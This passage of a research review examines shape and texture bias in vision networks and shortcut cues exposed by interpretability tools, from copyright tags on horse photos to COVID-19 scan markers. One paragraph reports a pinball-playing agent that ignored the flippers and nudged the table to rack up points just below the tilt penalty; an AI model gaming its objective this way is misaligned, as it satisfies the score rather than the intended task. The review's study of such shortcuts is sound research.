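The most recent broad comparison uses silhouettes. Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, tested 26 vision-language models on objects with all colour, texture, background and interior detail removed. On their hardest set, 1,160 Pokémon characters that the model had to name exactly, the leading commercial models differed widely:

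| Model | Full-colour picture (% correct) | Silhouette (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 53.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6 | 27.4 |

Baranwal and colleagues describe a universal collapse in performance without texture, but their figures are more mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost no accuracy. On thin objects such as wire shapes, 16 open-weight models averaged 47.5 percent in colour and 46.5 percent in silhouette. On ImageNet categories, their average fell from 41.4 to 6.2 percent. The researchers also argue that larger models do no better, since open-weight models of every size named between 1 and 5 percent of the Pokémon silhouettes. Most of these models could hardly name the characters in colour either, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

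A silhouette also lacks much more than texture, including eyes, joints and contours inside the outline, which most definitions count as part of an object's shape. White silhouettes on black are also as unfamiliar as the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues distrusted. The team that tested the silhouettes adds that it limited them to 200 pixels, which may have reduced accuracy. The large drops show that these models often need more than an outline to name an object, but not that the loss of texture caused the drops.

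Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* that large vision-language models remain highly vulnerable to corrupted images, and they analyse the failures in terms of shape and texture. The newest models in the silhouette comparison date from 2025, and developers have since released several stronger generations. There appears to be no published cue-conflict result for the leading models of late 2026, so it is an open question whether they would call a cat with an elephant's skin a cat, though this would be easy to test.

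## What the layers encode about texture and shape

When a network classifies an image of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "elephant", its activations may not encode the cat's outline, or they may encode it but the outline has little effect on the output. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish these cases, so several groups have looked for shape and texture information in the hidden layers. Most of them find a good deal of shape information in networks that classify by texture.

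### Shape in networks that answer by texture

Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from two frozen ImageNet-trained networks, ResNet-50 and AlexNet (an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012), using the 2018 cue-conflict images. One probe predicted which of the 16 categories had supplied an image's shape, and another predicted which had supplied its texture. Random guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time.

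| | Probe reads shape (%) | Probe reads texture (%) | Network answers by shape (%) | Network answers by texture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9 | 65.6 | 19.3 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | 66.2 | 80.9 | 15.7 | 44.9 |

Probes can still decode shape from the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, but shape becomes harder to decode after that. AlexNet ends in fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from all the activations of the previous layer. Across these layers, probes decode shape less well and texture better. In ResNet-50, shape becomes harder to decode at the pooling step, which replaces each feature's map of activations with its average and so discards where in the picture the feature occurred. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information.

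That can only be part of the explanation. ResNet-50 has a single linear layer after pooling, and this layer can use anything that a linear probe can still decode from the pooled features. Some of the preference for texture must therefore come from that layer's weights, as in the two-number network.

AlexNet's loss of shape information also depends on the training images. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated the share of each layer's units that encodes shape or texture, using a different method, explained below. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the shape share fell from 21.7 percent after the last convolutional layer to 18.0 percent in the last hidden layer, while the texture share rose from 23.8 to 30.6 percent. In an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet, both shares hardly changed between those layers. Fully connected layers can evidently keep shape information,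 but they discard some of it when texture predicts the labels.

Hermann and colleagues trained the probes on conflict pictures, whereas each network's own output layer was trained only on photographs, so the gap between 66 and 16 percent overstates how much shape information ResNet-50 could have used but didn't. Comparing the shape score with the texture score is riskier still. Judging by the size of the test sets, most test pictures showed an object that the shape probe had already been trained on in another texture, which would make its task easier. The texture task, by contrast, is hard for people, and observers whom Geirhos and colleagues told to answer by texture named the right one only 14.2 percent of the time. Style transfer defines texture through the features of an ImageNet-trained convolutional network, which helps explain why another such network encodes it well.

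A probe can also pick out a signal that makes up very little of the representation. To check for this, Hermann and colleagues labelled each conflict picture by its five nearest neighbours in activation space, leaving out neighbours made from the same source pictures. In the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, the neighbours matched only the texture for 60.5 percent of the pictures and only the shape for 4.3 percent. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, the figures were 12.6 and 10.2 percent, and for three-quarters of the pictures the neighbours matched neither cue, even though both cues can be decoded well from that layer with a linear probe.

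### Counting shape and texture units

Islam and colleagues wanted to know how much of a layer is devoted to each cue. Their method has five steps:

1. Take photographs that contain a single object and repaint each one in five different textures.
2. Form two kinds of pair. A shape pair is one photograph in two textures. A texture pair is two photographs of different categories in the same texture.
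3. For each unit, compute the correlation ρ between its activation on one picture of a pair and its activation on the other, across many pairs. A unit that responds to dots has similar activations for a dotted dog and a dotted bus, so its correlation is high over texture pairs and low over shape pairs.
4. Use the correlation to bound the mutual information, which is the amount that one activation reveals about the other.
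5. Add up the correlations of all units to get one score for shape and one for texture, and set a baseline score for everything else. A softmax function, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, then divides the layer's units among shape, texture and the remainder.

The bound in the fourth step is

I ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

The method assumes that each unit's activations follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a correlation of 0.5 implies at least 0.14 nats (natural-log units) of information, and 0.9 implies at least 0.83.

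The results are shares of a fixed total, so "349 shape units" does not mean that 349 particular units passed a test. The sums must go through a rescaling that the paper does not describe, because a softmax over the raw sums would assign nearly every unit to the remainder. The table covers the last stage of each network, which has 2,048 units. Its final column comes from network dissection, an older method that Islam and colleagues used as a check.

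| Network and training images | Shape units | Texture units | Texture detectors (network dissection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 499 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 | – |
| ResNet-50, both, then ImageNet alone | 376 | 640 | – |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 284 | 825 | 592 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 278 | 839 | 623 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 276 | 841 | 537 |

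As expected, a network trained on stylized images has 187 more shape units and 215 fewer texture units than one trained on ordinary images. Nearly all of the difference is in the last two of the network's five stages. In the first stage, 12.5 percent of units encode shape regardless of the training images. In the last stage, 17.0 percent encode shape after ordinary training and 26.2 percent after stylized training.

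The absolute numbers are much less informative. A BagNet limited to squares nine pixels wide cannot detect the outline of a dog, yet the method counts 276 shape units in it, about four-fifths of ResNet-50's total. One reason is probably that the two pictures in a shape pair come from the same photograph, so they share more than the object's silhouette. They also share the background layout, the pattern of light and dark, and any contour fragments that the repainting leaves in place.

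Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, assigns concepts to individual units. It uses images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as an object, a material or a colour. For each unit, it finds the activation level that the unit exceeds only 0.5 percent of the time. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the area above that level. The overlap with a concept is the area shared by the marked region and the concept's labelled region, divided by the total area they cover together. The unit counts as a detector for the concept with the largest overlap, if that overlap is above 0.04.

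The labelled collection has no shape concepts, so Islam and colleagues could compare only texture, which they took to include material and colour. Both methods find more texture units in networks restricted to small squares, but dissection finds fewer in the nine-pixel BagNet than in the other two. Islam and colleagues suggest that some textures in the collection are too coarse to fit in nine pixels. They attribute the gap between the two methods' absolute counts to each method's adjustable settings and to the different images. A threshold of 0.04 is also lenient, since a unit can qualify when 96 percent of the combined area lies outside the overlap.

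### Outlines and labels

An object's category can be readable from a layer even if its full outline is not. To test for outlines, Islam and colleagues froze each network and trained small read-outs of one or three convolutional layers on its last stage. One read-out had to separate the object from the background, and another had to give every pixel the right category. The score is the same overlap measure, averaged over categories and given as a percentage.

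| ResNet-50 | Outline, photographs | Category, photographs | Outline, stylized images | Category, stylized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 58.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Trained on ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Trained for the read-out task itself | 82.2 | 68.1 | – | – |

On photographs, the ImageNet network comes within 2.4 points of a network trained to find outlines. But a network with random weights already reaches 58.0, so much of the score comes from the read-out and from information available without training. Islam and colleagues report that a network reaches 97 percent of its final outline score within ten of its 90 passes through ImageNet. Even counting only its improvement over the random network, it makes about nine-tenths of its gain in those ten passes, which is still early.

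In one example, a network trained on stylized images correctly labels a picture "bird", but a one-layer read-out recovers only part of the bird's silhouette and assigns several wrong categories to pixels inside it. The network can evidently label a shape without using all of it, which fits the suspicion, raised in the behavioural debate, that "shape" answers often depend on fragments of contour. However, a failed read-out is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the read-out may miss information that the network encodes. For the ImageNet network, using a three-layer read-out instead of a one-layer one raised the outline score on photographs from 70.6 to 79.8. The read-outs also appear to have been trained on ordinary photographs, in which case the stylized images were unfamiliar to them.

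Islam and colleagues then removed the units most strongly linked to shape or to texture and ran the read-outs again. In the network trained on stylized images, removing the top 300 shape units lowered the category score from 53.7 to 25.8. Removing 300 texture units lowered it to 27.9, and removing 300 units linked to neither lowered it to 30.1. They interpret the larger drop for shape units as greater reliance on those units, but the three results differ little compared with the size of each drop, and the outline score fell more when they removed texture units. The test also measures only what the read-out relies on, so the network's own classifier may rely on different units.

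### The arrangement of parts

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of pictures that contain exactly the same fragments of contour and differ only in how these are arranged, so the fragments themselves should matter less. Each pair is made from 16 square pieces in a grid, which form one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and another, such as an elephant, in a different order.

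The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes some of it at each step, following a text prompt. At each step, they computed one correction that made the image more like a wolf and another that made the shuffled image more like an elephant. They then unshuffled the second correction and applied both. This produced 72 pairs from nine animals. A model scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly, so a model that answers "wolf" for both arrangements because of wolf-like fur doesn't score. Guessing would succeed on about 1 percent of pairs.

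Across 86 models, the scores ranged from near chance to near the human level. The BagNets scored between 1 and 6 percent, so patterns along the seams between pieces are unlikely to reveal the answer. ResNet-50 scored 16.7 percent. A vision transformer trained on category labels scored 23.6 percent, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on captioned images, scored 77.8 percent, even though the two are about equally accurate on ImageNet. The medium-sized version of DINOv2, which was trained without captions, scored 61.1 percent. Training on stylized images, which greatly raises shape bias, had little or no effect on the scores.

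These scores do not completely isolate the arrangement of parts, because some of SigLIP's lead may come from familiarity with the pictures' style. All the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, and a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen far more paintings than one trained on ImageNet photographs.

In one of two further tests of the models' internals, the researchers limited attention in DINOv2 one block at a time. When each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps of it, the final representation changed a great deal and the score collapsed, most of all when the limit was applied in the middle layers. When each patch could draw only on patches further away, little changed. The researchers conclude that long-range interactions are necessary and sufficient for recognising the arrangement.

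The two restrictions cut off very different numbers of patches, though. DINOv2 divides the picture into 256 patches, and at most 13 lie within two steps of any one patch. The local condition therefore cuts off at least 243 patches and the distant condition no more than 13. Cutting off 243 patches at random would be a useful control. The transformer trained on labels provides a partial control, because the same restriction disrupted it less, but its score also had less room to fall.

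The other test measured how similar a model's activations were for different pairs of pictures. In EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with captions, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar activations in the early layers. Just past the midpoint, activations for pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar activations through to the last layer. Together with the nearest-neighbour result, this suggests that local detail dominates ResNet-50's representation, even though a probe can recover the shape category from it two-thirds of the time.

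### How networks and people represent texture

*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that VGG-19, an older convolutional network that neuroscientists often use as a model of vision, represents texture much as people do. One might expect this similarity if convolutional networks favour texture. The study compared VGG-19 with three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, which generates images piece by piece.

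The researchers made three simplified copies of each of 5,640 photographs of textures. The simplest copies are black and white squares that match only the photograph's correlations between neighbouring pixels. The next are grey images that match a larger set of statistics. The most detailed are colour images that match correlations between VGG-19's features.

To compare two sets of activations, A and B, they took each picture's nearest neighbour in A and looked up its rank r among that picture's neighbours in B. With N pictures, the measure is

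Information Imbalance = (2 / N²) × (sum of r over all pictures)

It is close to 0 when neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and close to 1 when A and B are unrelated. The results below are 1 minus this value, so a higher number means A and B are more alike.

In CLIP, the photographs and the two more detailed kinds of copy scored at least 0.9 with one another and about 0.35 with the black and white squares. The other two transformers showed the same pattern. In VGG-19, no pair scored above about 0.1. Fifty-one people then saw three textures for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. They easily spotted the black and white squares but often confused the other three kinds. The transformers' scores correlated strongly with people's accuracy, unlike VGG-19's.

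de Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture is the main cause, but their evidence for this is thin. They tested one convolutional network, a limitation they acknowledge. They treat ImageNet as training data common to all four models, although CLIP learned from captioned web images. The correlation with human accuracy uses only six points, one for each pair of texture types, and mostly reflects whether the black and white squares stand apart from the rest.

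The low scores within VGG-19 may also depend on how the team prepared the network's activations. The most detailed copies match the photographs on VGG-19's own feature correlations, averaged over the whole image, so a representation that ignored position should have placed the two close together. The copies move features around, so a score of 0.1 suggests that the activations being compared still contained each feature's position. The team averaged the transformers' activations over all positions. Repeating the comparison with the same averaging for VGG-19 would show how much of the difference remains.

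### Recordings from monkeys

People classify objects by shape, but texture is easier than shape to decode from the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway for recognising objects. Jagadeesh and Livingstone (2024), in *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex*, recorded from neurons there while monkeys viewed objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. The neurons responded to both shape and texture. When the researchers used these responses to decide which of two pictures matched a third, the choices were biased towards the picture with the same texture, about as strongly as those of artificial networks.

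Jagadeesh and Livingstone infer that shape-based perception needs further computation, perhaps in areas that receive this area's output. If they are right, a brain or network can have a representation dominated by texture without relying mainly on texture in its behaviour, because a later stage can weight the cues differently.

That inference combines data from monkey neurons with data on human behaviour, and monkeys may not behave as people do. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to recognise ten kinds of object and tested them on the 2018 pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Their accuracy was between 80 and 89 percent on pictures without a conflict, but varied widely on those with one, falling to 14 percent for elephants with the texture of chairs. The monkeys' errors partly matched activity in the inferotemporal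 cortex. Some of the apparent gap between representation and behaviour may therefore be a difference between species.

Results also seem to depend on where in the inferotemporal cortex one records. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel and Integrated Processing of Shape and Texture in Primate Inferotemporal cortex*, found separate groups of neurons for animal shapes and animal textures in the middle of this region. Further forward, the same neurons responded to both. A recording from one small site in the middle could therefore make the whole region look biased towards shape or texture.

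Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, applied the same test to neurons and artificial units. They used a neuron's firing rate to steer two image generators, one producing texture-like patterns and the other realistic objects, towards images that excited the neuron more. In the earliest visual area, the texture generator succeeded in all 10 sessions and the object generator in none. In an intermediate area, the texture generator succeeded in 37 of 38 sessions and the object generator in 20. In the rear part of the inferotemporal cortex, the two were almost level, at 67 and 65 of 106 sessions.

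In convolutional networks, the texture generator produced stronger activations than the object generator at every layer tested, including the output layer, where each unit stands for a kind of object. Some of this advantage may come from the texture generator's much better ability to reproduce arbitrary photographs. But the advantage disappeared when the same two generators were tested on neurons in the inferotemporal cortex.

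The two images that excited a given neuron usually looked quite different overall but shared a local detail, such as a curved brown edge that formed a bird's neck in one of them, so those neurons do not necessarily encode whole shapes. Their preference also shifted from the texture-like images to the object-like ones during a single brief response. A standard convolutional network computes each layer once, so a unit's preference cannot shift in this way.

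## Shortcuts found by inspecting trained image models

Researchers had shape and texture in mind before they examined a network. Inspection has also revealed cues that nobody suspected, in models trained normally on unaltered data. Inspecting a model's internals usually gave researchers only a suspicion, which they then had to confirm, most often by editing an image and seeing the model's answer change.

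### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network trained first on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design in which a fixed procedure summarises the edge patterns in several regions of the picture and a linear model classifies the picture from those summaries. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 percent for the network.

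To see what each score came from, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and passes it back through the layers until every pixel has a share. A unit j that holds relevance R_j returns it to its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of input i to unit j, typically the input's activation multiplied by the connecting weight. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Plotting these scores as colours gives a heatmap. In the two-number network from the first section, the rule divides an ordinary cat's score of 1.2 into 0.2 for shape and 1.0 for texture.

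For pictures of horses, the network's relevance was mainly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was mainly on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. According to Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the benchmark's pictures came from an automatic search of the photo site Flickr, and neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years.

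Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse, while the network's prediction barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

The best-known shortcut in this literature therefore comes from a model that is not a neural network. The edits were also made to individual pictures, so they show that the tag could decide the model's answer but not how often it did. Most horse pictures had no tag, and in many of those the relevance was on hurdles and other showjumping equipment.

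### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

An expert can read a few dozen heatmaps but not thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the heatmaps automatically:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in a category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between them.
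4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

SpRAy sorted the heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four groups. Heatmaps in one group centred on the horse and rider, and those in another on hurdles and similar context. Heatmaps in the other two centred on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. Some later methods for removing shortcuts use such clusters to group training images.

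SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories themselves. In one group of aeroplane heatmaps, the relevance lay along the edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating their outermost pixels. This usually created smooth bands of blue around aeroplanes, a cue the team had not intended. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that it relied on the bands.

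The same paper describes a network that learned to play a video pinball game from the screen. Late in training, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the flippers. The researchers watched its games and found that the network never used them. Instead, it nudged the table to keep the ball rolling over a scoring switch, just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty.

Relevance heatmaps work well for tags, borders and flippers because each occupies separate pixels in the image. A cat's fur and its outline largely share the same pixels, so a heatmap centred on the cat gives little evidence about whether a network relies on texture or shape.

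### Swapping backgrounds

The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an "aeroplane". Every photograph has a background, so researchers can measure reliance on backgrounds over a whole test set instead of demonstrating it on a few pictures.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how backgrounds affect image classifiers' accuracy on nine broad ImageNet categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Because pasting leaves artefacts that could lower accuracy on their own, they compared two sets of pasted pictures. Each object's background came from another picture of its own category in the first set, and from a picture of a randomly chosen category in the second. The difference in accuracy between the two sets, which they call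 the background gap, measures the effect of the background's category.

The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, in percent. Guessing would score 11 percent.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background from the same category | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Background from a random category | 76.3 | 75.6 |
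| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Background alone | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The two networks are equally accurate on ordinary pictures, yet one relies on backgrounds more than twice as much as the other. Xiao and colleagues investigated whether finer categories or more training images explained the difference and found no evidence that either did.

They also report that standard networks need the background to classify about 35 percent of the pictures correctly. That figure is less reliable than the gap because it counts every picture that a network classified correctly in its original form but wrongly on a random background, including any errors caused by the cutting and pasting itself. The table suggests that such errors are common, since accuracy falls by 6 to 14 points even when the new background comes from the right category.

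For 87.5 percent of the objects, the team found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's category. The most effective insect background did this for 52 percent of the objects that were not insects.

Among five architectures trained on the nine categories, the most accurate correctly classified 45.7 percent of pictures from the background alone, compared with 41.5 percent for the least accurate. But its background gap was smaller, at 13 points compared with 22. It could extract slightly more information from backgrounds but relied on them less when the object was visible. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds reduced this reliance much further, but somewhat lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

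### A map of hidden activations

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) starts from a hidden layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, whereas heatmaps and background swaps start from the input. The researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. A program then arranged the million activation vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture by adjusting an image until it produced similar activations.

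They also estimated how much each vector h supports each category, using

h · ∇_h (score for the category)

where ∇_h is the rate at which the score changes as the activations change. With these estimates they could compare two categories and display only the parts of the map that favour one over the other.

In the comparison between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the cells favouring "scuba diver" included something round, shiny and metallic that supported "steam locomotive" even more strongly. The researchers inferred that the network recognised air tanks with a feature it also used for locomotives. In the comparison between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the shark cells resembled the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

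Unlike the horse tag, this error comes from a visual resemblance. A shark's white teeth and pink mouth look enough like a stitched baseball for one feature to respond to both, even though sharks and baseballs do not appear together in photographs. The map also showed a more ordinary shortcut for telling "frying pan" from "wok". It linked noodles to woks, presumably because noodles appeared in more of the training pictures of woks than of frying pans. Adding noodles to a frying pan had a weaker effect than adding the baseball did.

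For each comparison, Carter and colleagues tested ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the answer to the intended category in about two in five images, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They included a patch of random noise as a control, in case any patch worked just by covering part of the object. The success rate applies only to hand-chosen examples in a single network, and the researchers note that many comparisons yield no such patch, so it does not show how often a suspicion drawn from the map would be right. But they did get the idea of the baseball from the map, and would have had little reason to try it otherwise.

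### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many networks that appeared to detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, doctoral students working with Su-In Lee at the University of Washington, suspected a shortcut before examining any model, because in the usual training set all the positive scans came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A network could therefore succeed by recognising which collection a scan came from.

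To test this, researchers trained networks using the published methods, then used scans from a different source to stand in for new hospitals (Allen School, 2021). Accuracy stayed high on held-out scans from the original source but fell by half on the others. The researchers had expected fewer problems with a second training set, whose scans all came from one region, but networks trained on it showed a similar drop.

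A drop in accuracy doesn't reveal which cues failed to transfer, so the team used saliency maps, which highlight the image regions that matter most to a prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the corners of the scan, the diaphragm, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes two follow-up tests. In one, the researchers swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative scan and found that the networks' performance depended on the markers. In the other, they used generative networks to make negative scans look positive and vice versa, and the altered scans usually fooled the audited networks.

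The marker swap is the more specific test because it changes only one cue. A generative network may change several things, possibly including real signs of disease, so its success shows only that the audited networks relied on at least one of them. The team also tried different architectures, which mattered much less than the data.

According to the Allen School, at least one of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether anyone used it for treatment. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

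### Shortcuts learned before any labels

Many developers now take an encoder that someone else has trained on a large collection of images without task-specific labels, and train a small classifier on its representations. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found shortcuts in several such encoders, including one for medical images.

One study recreated the early-pandemic problem by combining 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 scans from a mixed public collection on GitHub. A classifier trained on the outputs of PubMedCLIP, a medical encoder, reached 88.6 percent accuracy on these scans, with both classes weighted equally. All the errors were in the GitHub scans, where accuracy was 75.2 percent and 40 percent of the patients without COVID-19 were classified as positive.

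An encoder has no category score to pass back to the pixels, so the team explained the similarity between two images. They used a version of relevance propagation that scores each pair of places, one in each image. For the pairs of COVID-19 scans that they show, most of the similarity came from written annotations in both scans. This could explain the false positives, since annotations would not separate the two classes within the GitHub collection. Other differences between the collections could also contribute, so the error rate alone does not confirm the role of the text.

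In ordinary photographs, CLIP's representations of two garbage trucks were similar partly because both pictures had a text logo in the corner. When the researchers added a logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained on images alone, relied on the truck itself, but their similarity scores for photographs of fish came from the people holding the fish. On a balanced set of pictures that all included people, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 percent with SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 percent with Barlow Twins. Selecting those pictures may also have made the task harder, but an ordinary supervised network was generally more stable under such changes.

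Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. Text in a picture helps CLIP match the picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to different crops of one photograph, and a person in the centre makes the crops easier to match. Different encoders relied on different cues for the same trucks, which supports this explanation. Because CLIP's captions provide a kind of supervision, SimCLR and Barlow Twins are clearer examples of shortcuts that arise without labels.

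One detector of factory defects measures how far a new picture is, pixel by pixel, from pictures of flawless products. The researchers split the relevance by spatial frequency as well as by position and found that the detector relied partly on fine detail in the background. They confirmed this by resizing the images with a better method that removes such detail, which raised the share of missed defects from 4 to 26 percent.

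### Features found with sparse autoencoders

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects described in words. They looked at the 64 detections that activated each feature most. One feature responded to hands and was often active when the network predicted a knife or a mobile phone, even where the object was missing or hard to make out.

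Nandigramwar and colleagues conclude that the network may sometimes infer the object from the hand. They report no test of this, such as removing the feature or painting out the hands and checking whether the false knife predictions disappeared. Without such a test, the feature shows that the network encodes hands and that hands accompany certain predictions, but not that the network relies on them.

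*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined eight selected features from a network that classifies aircraft. Blurring the part of the picture where a feature was active clearly affected the predictions, but removing the feature from the representation had much smaller effects. The network may have stored the same evidence in several features. Blurring may also have damaged neighbouring details or made the picture unfamiliar. On this evidence, such features are better for finding where to look than for identifying what the network relies on.

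Ablation has given clearer results for shortcuts that researchers already knew about. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet categories with previously reported shortcuts. For each category, the researchers traced the most influential features for a single image and found the expected shortcut among them. Removing that feature reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut across the category, with little loss of overall accuracy. This shows that a feature can capture a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that the method would reveal an unknown one, because the researchers knew which cue to expect.

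Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate the search. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the outputs of later layers from features in earlier ones. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is

ŵ = P(s and t are both active) × w

where w comes from the transcoder's weights alone. The researchers look for likely shortcuts by comparing the strength of connections with how often the two features occur together.

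To check the connections, the researchers replaced the ten most important features for each of 50 categories with their average values. Accuracy fell from 60 to 22 percent in CLIP, from 76 to 62 percent in DINO (an encoder trained without labels) and from 70 to 44 percent in a transformer trained on labels. Replacing random features instead gave accuracies of 66, 73 and 66 percent, respectively. At least CLIP and the labelled transformer, where accuracy fell most, evidently rely on the features that the method ranks highly. But the test covers important features in general, most of which are presumably legitimate, so it does not show how many of the suspected shortcuts are real.

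Chen and colleagues believe theirs is the first attempt to discover shortcuts without prior knowledge of the domain. SpRAy has a good claim to have done this in 2019, since it revealed a shortcut based on padding around aeroplanes without anyone specifying that feature in advance.

### Shortcuts that inspection may have missed

All these methods end with a person looking at pictures and recognising something odd, so they favour cues that people can see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces left by cameras and image compression, which people generally cannot see. Such traces can predict what a picture shows. For example, in a large web collection, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

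Using linear probes, the researchers could often identify a picture's compression settings or camera from an encoder's representation. To test whether a classifier built on the encoder relied on compression traces, they gave test pictures the same compression settings as either the right or the wrong categories, and the classifier's accuracy changed. Networks trained on a version of ImageNet with a stronger link between compression and category were also more sensitive to such changes. A heatmap would probably have been little help, because compression affects the whole picture. The probes found these traces only because the researchers already suspected them and had labels for them.

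Networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. It ranks the regions of the image by average relevance for each network. If the audited network's ranking is unusually close to that of the network that predicts sex, the audited network may be using sex as a shortcut for the diagnosis. The method doesn't require anyone to recognise the cue, but someone must choose sex as the attribute to test, and the result is still a correlation.

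Rare cues are also easy to miss. The horse tag appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures, enough to form its own groups of heatmaps. A tag in one picture out of a thousand probably would not have formed a group, although it could still determine how the model classified that picture. The researchers missed even the aeroplane padding, which was common, when they read the heatmaps by eye.

Researchers cannot use published cases to estimate how many shortcuts a typical network contains, or what share of them inspection finds, because they publish the shortcuts they discover. When they find nothing, the network may have no shortcuts, or the method may have missed some. To tell which, they need networks whose shortcuts they know in advance, which in practice means planting them.

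## Planted shortcuts as tests of the inspection methods

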